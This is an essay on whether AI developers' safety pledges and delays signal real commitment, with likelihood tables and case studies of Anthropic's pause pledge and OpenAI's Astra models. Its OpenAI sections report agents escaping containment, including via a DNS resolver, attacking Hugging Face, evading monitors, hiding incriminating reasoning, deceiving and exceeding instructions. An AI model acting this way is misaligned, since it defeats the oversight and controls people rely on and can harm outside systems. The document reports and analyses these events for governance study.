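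The protections were a set of classifiers and more than 100 new security controls. The classifiers are AI models that monitor a conversation and block dangerous answers. At first they covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic could exempt customers it had vetted. The security controls protected the weights. For example, an employee who needed access to the weights had to give a reason and get a second person's approval. Under the framework, 5% to 10% of employees were expected to work on security, and 5.2% did.

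Anthropic described the extra computing cost of the classifiers as "moderate". An earlier research version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model and made it refuse about one more conversation in every 260. An extra cost of that size is a real sacrifice for a company that sells access to its models, though far smaller than losing all of the product's revenue for months.

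The cost soon fell. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger system that cost 50% more than the earlier kind, and then a version that cut that cost more than fortyfold, to less than 4% of the earlier kind's cost. If the original overhead was 23.7%, the new overhead would be around 1%, though the underlying models had also changed. The new system flagged only one exchange in 2,000. Keeping such a safeguard today therefore shows less commitment than adopting it did in 2025.

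A committed developer was probably more likely than an opportunist to activate ASL-3. An opportunist could have used the ambiguous test results to justify launching without the safeguards. The work was also demanding. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the 2026 version of the company's framework, Williams and Freund mention that Holden Karnofsky, who led that revision, stressed how much effort the protections had taken.

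But an opportunistic company would also have had reasons to activate the safeguards. They let the launch go ahead, protected valuable model weights, and made the company less likely to be blamed for a biological attack. Anthropic could also remove them if it later decided that the model didn't need them.

Anthropic had also made the promise easier to keep. Eight days before the launch, it narrowed the security standard in its framework, according to its record of changes. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the amended version excluded all sophisticated insiders, including employees who can request access to the systems that process the weights. This may have been an honest correction of an unrealistic standard, but an opportunistic company would have had just as much reason to make it.

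Suppose that 90% of committed developers and 60% of opportunists would have activated these safeguards. The likelihood ratio would be 1.5, and an outsider who had thought the two types equally likely would be 60% sure that the developer was committed.

### Ten cheap promises and one costly act

The same arithmetic shows how much an outsider can learn from a whole record. All the probabilities in the next table are assumptions chosen to illustrate the method, and the outsider always starts from even odds.

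| What the outsider sees | Chance if committed | Chance if an opportunist | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the developer is committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cheap promises kept | 0.95 each | 0.90 each | 1.72 | 63% |
| One costly act | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.67 | 73% |
| One cheap promise broken | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 33% |
| No costly act when one was called for | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 22% |

Even a committed developer sometimes misses a deadline or misjudges whether a costly act is necessary, so none of its chances is 100%.

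Each cheap promise kept multiplies the odds that a developer is committed by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so it takes 18 of them to match one costly act. A broken promise halves the odds, which cancels about 13 kept ones. A developer that has kept ten and broken one therefore has a 46% probability of being committed. A lapse is less conclusive here than in the chain-store game, because committed developers sometimes lapse too.

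If trust became so valuable that 70% of opportunists would also perform the costly act, the outsider's belief would rise only to 53%, lower than after ten small promises.

### Promises kept for a common reason

The 63% figure assumes that the ten promises are independent, so that knowing an opportunist has kept nine doesn't help predict whether it will keep the tenth. In practice, a company often keeps many promises for the same reason. A law may require several reports, or a large customer may insist on a security certificate that covers a dozen controls.

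In the extreme case, an opportunist either has a competent compliance department and keeps all ten promises, or lacks one and keeps none. Suppose 90% of opportunists and 95% of committed developers have such a department. Keeping all ten promises is then no stronger evidence of commitment than keeping one, and the outsider's belief that the developer is committed rises from 50% to only 51%. If the promises instead fall into three independent groups, with the promises in each group kept or broken together, it rises to 54%.

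Counting one act several times causes the same mistake. Wang and colleagues point out that the White House commitments, an international code from the G7 countries and the Seoul commitments all include assessing the risks of a company's models. A developer that carries out one assessment can claim to have kept three promises, even though an outsider has learned only one thing about it.

A costly act is less likely to share its cause with many others, though it can. If a regulator privately threatened to block a model's release, an opportunist would delay the release as readily as a committed developer would.

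### Developers choose what they promise

In models where partners start small, one side sets the stakes to test the other. AI developers mostly choose the commitments they are tested on, so an opportunistic developer can build an excellent record by promising only what it would have done anyway.

Suppose an opportunist makes five easy promises and has a 99% chance of keeping each. A committed developer makes ten harder ones and has a 90% chance of keeping each, because some depend on research that may fail. The opportunist has a 95% chance of keeping all its promises, and the committed developer only 35%. An outsider who knew these figures, but saw only that a developer had broken no promises, should lower its estimate of the chance that the developer is committed from 50% to 27%.

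Outsiders would learn more by examining what companies promised as well as counting broken promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework combining the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%, so the companies could have promised much more by adopting practices already in each other's frameworks.

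Most companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. A company can keep a promise to consider a pause by holding a meeting about it, which is as easy for an opportunistic company as for any other.

Legal penalties may encourage this vagueness. Stelling and colleagues explain that California's law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, but that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. Fines make breaking a promise more expensive, so developers should keep more of their promises, and specific promises should be more credible. But fines also give every developer a reason to promise less. A $1 million fine would hardly deter a company that stood to gain hundreds of millions from releasing a model.

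Developers also influence when a promise falls due, because they judge for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's own argument that its old framework gave it a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because crossing one would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause. An outsider who sees no broken promise can't easily tell whether the model was still far from the threshold or the developer had interpreted doubtful evidence in its own favour.

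Finally, a developer can withdraw a promise before having to keep it. If a company pledges to pause, benefits from the resulting trust for two years and drops the pledge when a pause begins to look likely, a tally of broken promises won't include it. Outsiders judging the company's type from its record have to count the withdrawal too, and ask whether a committed developer would have been as likely to withdraw.

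## Anthropic: a pause pledge withdrawn and a training run delayed in 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, having never paused under it. Nine months later, it delayed a training run, although no such promise required it to.

### What the 2023 policy promised

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they could be and set required safeguards for each level. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to comply with the safety procedures for the relevant level. Scaling meant making models more capable through more computing power or better algorithms. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*,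 a document for the British government, Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the policy, which it was adopting unilaterally.

Under the pledge, Anthropic would test a model for dangerous abilities each time the effective computing power used to train it quadrupled, and at least every three months. If a test triggered a warning and the safeguards for the next level weren't ready, the company would stop training and examine the model. It could resume if it found that the test had been too sensitive. Otherwise it would wait until safeguards against theft of the model were in place.

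Anthropic expected the third level's requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might start to matter within a year or two. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Doing so would have made the pledge more believable, because a firm that can survive six months without a new model loses less by pausing.

In 2023 Anthropic could imagine loosening the policy's restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote added that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one. The second version, in October 2024, had a broader escape clause. According to Williams and Freund, of the research centre GovAI, it allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds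 without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then press the American government to act.

| Version | Promise about pausing | Exception for rivals |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause whenever safeguards lag | Extreme emergency only |
| October 2024 | The same | A rival reaches a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or its rivals are also safe | No longer needed |

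Anthropic also kept the right to amend the policy. Its board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. The company expected most changes to be incremental.

### How employees described its force

Some Anthropic employees described the pledge as firmer than this. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz collected their statements in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, after the company withdrew the pledge. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the pledge. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, recalls employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses had his crew bind him before they sailed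 past the Sirens. Some told him that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers.

Hubinger later explained that he meant only that the policy showed where the lines were, not that they would never move. Drake Thomas, another employee, thinks critics have taken Hubinger's comment out of context. But Thomas also wrote that much of the 2023 text, and what many employees said about it in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments look far more "ironclad" than they should have. He counts himself among those who acted poorly. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision and was not at the company when it made the pledge, seems to have always described the pledge as weaker than that.

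Thomas doubts that anyone at the company had ever settled what "commitment" meant. The company had no internal version with a clearer definition. He recalls staff discussing something like the new policy as early as January 2025, more than a year before the public saw it. Outsiders who relied on the pledge during that year therefore knew less than the staff did about how long it might last.

### What version 3.0 dropped and kept

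Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It replaces a general promise to pause with a list of safeguards that Anthropic thinks the whole industry should adopt but "cannot commit to following" by itself. These include security strong enough to stop well-resourced governments from stealing model weights.

Two new kinds of document partly replace the withdrawn pledge. Anthropic publishes its goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, describes them as "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress toward them. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, it must explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it decides to go ahead largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

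Anthropic left all its existing safeguards in place and promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals did. It therefore kept the commitment it had already done the work to meet and dropped the pause pledge, whose burden was still to come.

In an appendix, Anthropic still makes two narrower promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If instead it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it matches them.

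In both situations, Anthropic gives up relatively little by delaying, because it either has a lead or has rivals that are making similar sacrifices. An opportunist could therefore keep these promises more easily than the old one. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the conditions hold, and it admits that it will often lack the information to be sure. By 8 July, Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four more times and kept an appendix on competitors.

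### The case for withdrawing it

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one stops to build safeguards while the others carry on, the company says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky added that there was too little political will to slow AI down.

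The commenter RogerDearnaley puts rough numbers on this reasoning on LessWrong. In the example, things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic is the first to build very powerful AI, and a 60% chance if a rival is. If a pause cut Anthropic's chance of being first from 50% to 20%, the overall chance of a good outcome would fall from 70% to 64%. If the pause also made Anthropic's AI safer, raising the 80% to 90%, the overall chance would still be only 66%. But if it also persuaded rivals to take more care, raising their 60% to 65%, the overall chance would be 70%, the same as without a pause.

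The argument therefore depends on how rivals and governments would respond to a pause. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and might have prompted others to act. They doubt that a Risk Report admitting to unacceptable risk would have the same effect. They also note that a company that blames a collective action problem ought to push harder for regulation. The argument also depends on Anthropic being safer than its rivals, and each rival may believe the same about itself.

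Even so, Williams and Freund conclude that withdrawing the pledge was better than the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, but the company believed it would then have fallen behind. It could also have kept the pledge and later used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate how much danger its own models added. Williams and Freund preferred an open change to a commitment that the company would not have followed. They had already thought a pause unlikely, so the change affected their expectations less than those of people who had believed the pledge.

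### The case that Anthropic broke a promise

Mowshowitz and Habryka partly agree with this. Neither argues that Anthropic should have paused simply because it had said it would, and Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks abandoning it was right. They complain that people had relied on the policy, and they think a company that breaks a promise for good reasons should still bear the consequences.

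Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, thought the pledge had helped Anthropic to dismiss critics and to recruit people who worried about safety. He thought it had also supported the case for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more willing to consider stricter rules. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some part in recruitment but disagreed about regulation, because the people who wrote the first version had hoped that governments would turn such commitments into law.

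Mowshowitz also writes that Anthropic had earlier given many people the impression that it would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, and then it did. He expects it to treat its new commitments the same way, and suggests that it write "intending" rather than "committed". But he credits the company for announcing the change to its commitments early, which he says showed "higher integrity than silently breaking them later".

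The critics and the GovAI researchers largely agree that the withdrawal was sensible, but they disagree about how much it should lower confidence in Anthropic's next promise.

### Which model fits the withdrawal

Some of the facts fit an opportunist exploiting the trust it has built. Anthropic benefited from the pledge for 29 months, never paused under it, and dropped it as its models approached the more demanding thresholds. But Sobel's enemy profits from a lie that the receiver still believes, whereas Anthropic announced that it had dropped the pledge before acting against it. An opportunist with the 2024 escape clause could have kept the pledge, continued to gain trust, and invoked the clause when the pledge required a pause.

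A developer can still lose less trust by withdrawing a pledge early than by breaking it later. Suppose it would lose 100 units of trust by refusing to pause when a pause is due, and 40 by withdrawing the pledge beforehand. Ignoring the trust that the pledge earns in the meantime, a developer that knows it won't pause will withdraw early once it thinks the chance of a pause coming due is above 40%. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a pause would hand the lead to careless rivals, "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. A developer that knew it wouldn't pause would withdraw its pledge at that point, whether or not it cared about safety.

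The limit on trust described in the first section explains more. The 2023 pledge set no maximum length for a pause, so nobody could know what keeping it would cost. For example, a firm that would bear a cost of up to 90 to protect its reputation, and for which a pause costs 10 a month, would keep its promise if the missing safeguards took six months to build but break it if they took a year. Some future safeguards could have taken much longer. According to Williams and Freund, Karnofsky maintains that the highest standards for protecting model weights are not currently possible.

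Competition also made the pledge harder to keep. A month's delay uses up half of a two-month lead over rivals but only a small part of a two-year lead. Anthropic responded by promising less, much as the firms in Rotemberg and Saloner's model settle for a lower price in a boom.

The text supports reading the promise as conditional from October 2024, but not before. The 2023 exception covered something close to a world emergency, and the footnote about other companies' models counted against that reading. Version 3.0 also goes further than the 2024 clause. Under that clause, as Williams and Freund describe it, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic may now be the first to cross a dangerous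 threshold, which the old clause did not excuse.

The withdrawal therefore best fits the case in which keeping a promise would mean giving up more than the firm's reputation is worth. This doesn't settle what type of company Anthropic is. A developer that keeps its word whatever the consequences would have kept the pledge, or warned from the start that it might withdraw it. But a developer that cares a great deal about safety might have withdrawn the pledge if it believed that pausing while other developers continued would make the world less safe. The withdrawal is strong evidence that Anthropic puts its own judgement of the consequences above its earlier pledges, and much weaker evidence about how highly it values safety. Mowshowitz writes that outsiders are left to decide how much they trust the company's leaders to choose wisely.

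### Three delays in one essay

In September 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive. He published a sequel on 30 November, mainly about legislation, in which he also disclosed what his company had done voluntarily. There were three separate delays:

| Action | What it affects | Reason given | Length |
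|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining put back from November to January | The next generation of models, which does not exist yet | To improve security for the weights and the model's alignment | At least six weeks |
| General releases paused | New frontier models, some of whose launches moved back | Classifiers that detect misuse were not good enough | Until the classifiers improve |
| Internal use limited | One frontier model | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls | Not stated |

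Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. So the first action is a short training pause, while the other two are decisions to withhold models that Anthropic had already built.

Press accounts did not always distinguish the three. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a single six-week delay to the public release and internal use of one model, though it also quotes the passage that treats these separately. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) leads with the pause in releases. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) distinguishes all three.

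A company loses sales immediately when it holds back a finished model. Delaying the training run costs Anthropic revenue only later, when the model arrives late, because the model would have earned nothing in those six weeks anyway. Anthropic's existing products stayed on sale throughout, including two models released on 9 November.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic delayed pretraining because it had decided that the next generation of models called for a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, not because of a security incident or a credible concern about one. It would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. According to Rojas, the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that build more capable models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in the preceding months.

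The essay also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei recommends that the law require a much longer wait.

### How much the delay cost

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as arguing that a "six-week delay is very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He also says they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead and about an eighth to a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months.

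The delay hurt Anthropic less than it might seem. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research in the meantime, which Amodei expected to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. A delay also hurts a developer less if its competitors are slowing down too, and RogerDearnaley believes that safety problems had already set OpenAI back by about as much that autumn.

Investors gave no clear sign of alarm. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, raising $81 billion. On the day of Amodei's essay its shares closed 15.9% higher, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The report doesn't explain the rise, and the share price of a company that has been listed for eleven days can jump for many reasons, so the rise doesn't show that the delay did Anthropic no harm.

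The delay may help safety less than it hurts the company. In a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, postponing pretraining by six weeks while other research continues delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

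The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid progress. The same model predicts that it would then delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Lifland calls the essay a step in the right direction, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China.

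These figures depend on an uncertain model, and the six-week delay was not only meant to postpone dangerous capabilities. If Anthropic uses the time to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if the next model arrives almost on schedule. But a developer's own loss matters more for judging its type than the benefit to the world.

### Doubts about motive

The LessWrong commenter Archimedes asked whether the delay might be "safety-washing". Perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of their training anyway. If so, an opportunist would have lost almost nothing by announcing a delay. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that Anthropic had announced the delay so publicly that an employee would probably expose a false one. That makes an outright lie less likely, but it does less to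 rule out a real delay at a convenient time, because an employee would have little to expose.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had questioned more broadly whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. That was in September, before anyone outside Anthropic knew of the delay, when the company was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares. A leading company can gain from a general slowdown that preserves its position. But that motive better explains a call for everyone to slow down than a decision to slow down alone, which lets rivals catch up.

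Amodei presents the delays as part of a longer record. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that in October Amodei defended the company by citing, among other things, its decision to hold back its Mythos model for four months. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) answers in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances. He considers the safety standard it sets for the industry "woefully inadequate".

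A commenter called Afterimage defended the delay with an argument similar to Kreps and Wilson's. He did not expect Amodei to fake a pause now, because that would sacrifice trust in Anthropic for a very minor gain. He would expect a fake pause only in the "endgame", within a few months of superintelligence. If he is right, the delay was probably genuine, but it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do when the stakes are highest, because an opportunist would also have made it.

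### A costly act that no pledge required

Anthropic's policy probably did not require it to delay the training run. One of the two remaining promises applies only if the company is clearly ahead, but Amodei called the delay expensive because the competition was so close. The other applies only if every relevant rival can make a strong case for its own safety. Amodei also lists the delays among the company's "voluntary and unilateral actions".

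A voluntary delay is better evidence of a company's motives than one made under a pledge, because nobody can explain it by the fear of being caught breaking a promise. Suppose an outsider thinks a developer is equally likely to be one that values safety highly or an opportunist. The percentages for delaying in this table are invented to show the effect:

| | Developers that value safety delay | Opportunists delay | Belief that it values safety, after a delay | After no delay |
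|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge in force | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| No pledge | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |

Without the pledge, a delay raises the outsider's belief to 75% rather than 60%. But delays fall from 75% of cases to 40%, and a failure to delay reveals less because the company has broken no promise. Outsiders can learn more from Anthropic's decision in November than they could have from compliance with the old policy, but they have less reason to count on a similar decision next time.

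Without a pledge, the company also decides when a delay is due, how long it lasts and what counts as enough progress to end it, so it can choose a time when a six-week delay would do it little harm. The importer in the earlier example could not tell from orders of 100 what a supplier would do with an order of 300. Similarly, a six-week delay does not show what Anthropic would do if its safeguards needed another year.

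Amodei has made one statement that resembles the old pledge. He believes AI can be built safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The 2023 policy tied a pause to tests and a list of safeguards, which outsiders could at least partly check. Amodei's promise depends on what the company's leaders believe, so they could keep racing for years without visibly breaking it.

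When Anthropic withdrew the pledge, Mowshowitz wrote that there was more hope of a developer taking a particular stand now than of it keeping a promise to take one later. The November delay fits that prediction. He also said he would publicly admit he was wrong about the company if it ever paused "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly". Setting such a test in advance keeps critics from dismissing every sacrifice as too small and supporters from treating every one as proof.

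He did not say how long an extended period was. Six weeks without a new pretraining run, while other research continues, is probably too short, even if Amodei is right about the cost. Anthropic would come much closer to meeting the test if it extended the delay in January because its security was still not good enough, and kept to that decision after a rival released a better model.

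## OpenAI: training pauses and a shelved model in 2026

Anthropic delayed its training run after giving up its general promise to pause. OpenAI still had a rule requiring it to stop development if a model became dangerous enough, and in August 2026 it announced that a new model might have reached that point.

### What the rule required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It sets two thresholds for each. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development.

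A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development" of such a model until the company has specified safeguards and security standards that suit the danger.

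Besides this rule, the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, so writing a document is not enough under the framework to end a halt. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* repeats the safeguard requirement. An internal group of safety leaders judges whether the safeguards are good enough. The company's leadership can reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

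The framework allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. Anthropic's framework had a similar exception from 2024. OpenAI would have to announce the change, remain more protective than the rival and be satisfied that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

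### From the July breach to the launch of Astra

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a closed environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, describes the company's response. OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research whenever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume.

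OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber abilities in its next model, Astra, which had taken no part in the July attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. The main events of the next four months were as follows:

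| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Late July | Began the two-week pause in reinforcement learning |
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical |
| 18 August | Described the pause, kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and announced a revision of the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
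| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September | Detected another escape, after which it paused the training of its most capable models |
| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | Resumed training |
| November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the two-week pause to the July incident. The Critical rule was probably not the reason, because the pause began before OpenAI had concluded that Astra might be Critical. The rule is more relevant to what OpenAI did after 7 August, when it restricted work on Astra and held back the largest run, which was meant for future versions of the model.

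### A promise partly kept

| What OpenAI had written | What it stopped or changed | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| It would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable standards | Astra work that did not meet new security requirements, and the largest run until 28 August | Astra training and tests that met the requirements, smaller-scale training, other research and work on products |
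| A Critical model would have safeguards during development | Stronger isolation from the internet, and monitoring whenever Astra used tools | Some Astra work while OpenAI was still moving the rest to safer systems |
| A Critical model would have safeguards before release | Limits on who could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, and monitoring of its actions | The general release, 27 days after the first warning |
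| It expected to update the framework before any model became Critical | It announced a revision on 18 August | It rated and released Astra under the 2025 version |

OpenAI kept the promise to add safeguards, at least by its own judgement, but reinterpreted the promise to halt. Most readers would take "halt further development" to mean that all training of the model stops. OpenAI stopped only the work on Astra that fell short of its new standards.

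OpenAI has a reasonable defence. The rule requires a halt only until the company has specified suitable standards, and it had begun to define and apply stricter ones after the July attack. It also restricted Astra on a suspicion, 25 days before it announced that the model was Critical, although it could have waited for firmer evidence. None of its statements about Astra in August and September invoked the exception for rivals.

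On the other hand, OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical only after the large run had been going again for four days, and it released the model two days later. By then the company considered its safeguards adequate, so the finding did not halt anything. An opportunist could deliberately put off an unwelcome finding until it was ready to launch. OpenAI's early public warning makes it less likely that the company did this, because the warning drew attention to the question while the answer could still have delayed the release.

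Outsiders also have to rely heavily on OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards were adequate. The company reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests when testers tried to trick it, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date", meaning the most likely to behave as its developers intended.

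In *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critic on LessWrong rejected such claims about a model's alignment when they rest on tests of routine use. The critic had made the same objection to Anthropic's claims. A model that behaves well in ordinary tasks may still behave badly when it has more to gain.

OpenAI also disclosed unfavourable results. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published at the launch, reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes while reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. These abilities weaken one of the safeguards OpenAI had just expanded, because the monitoring relies partly on reading that reasoning. Disclosing them is better evidence of candour than publishing the favourable results, which any developer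 would want to do.

OpenAI had not published the promised revision of its framework when it released Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* explains that the company was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that it had mostly imagined in 2023. OpenAI said the new version would cover safeguards throughout training and deployment, which could make it stricter, but the revision could also remove the word "halt". Outsiders would learn more about OpenAI from whether it kept that word than from the announcement of a revision.

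### The escape of 20 September

*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes how an agent got out again less than three weeks after Astra's launch. The agent was working on an information-search task and was not supposed to have internet access. But it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot.

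Under the procedure OpenAI announced in August, staff have 30 minutes after an urgent alert to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes on 20 September, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports the shutdown failure.

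OpenAI therefore exceeded its 30-minute limit by about two hours, a month after announcing it. This was a technical failure, which could also have happened to a developer that sincerely meant to keep the limit.

After the escape, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research. It promised to resume training only after confirming that the gap was closed and attacking its own defences again to look for others. The pause did not affect products. Gangwar (2026) mentions in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in the same week.

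OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, explains that the company moved training into offline environments and had its strongest models try to break out. The models found ways to escape from virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI fixed the flaws in its environment and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the escape.

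These discoveries suggest that the company ended its August restrictions too soon. It restarted the large run on 28 August, and the escape happened 23 days later. Kahn concludes that the August measures were insufficient. A company might stop fixing its defences before they were sound because it was hurrying to catch up, or because it was careful but did not yet know how to test them.

On 18 November, OpenAI announced a much faster way to stop its models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the announcement, says a research model's output must end within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. If this works as described, a repeat of September's escape would be much shorter.

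METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but Reuters reports that the two groups had not verified this.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

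OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had cancelled the launch, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), the company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back.

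OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, so the Critical rule, which concerns what a model is able to do, does not explain the decision. The company applied an internal standard that outsiders could not have held it to, and most of them would never have known if it had lowered that standard. Like Anthropic's voluntary delay, the shelving is therefore better evidence of commitment than obeying a published rule would have been.

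But customers don't want a deceptive model either. GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to be better at working without human help, and a business that gives a model access to its files and accounts has good reason to avoid one that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI also announced the decision three days after disclosing the September escape. Releasing a model with these faults then would have been risky even for a company that cared only about sales.

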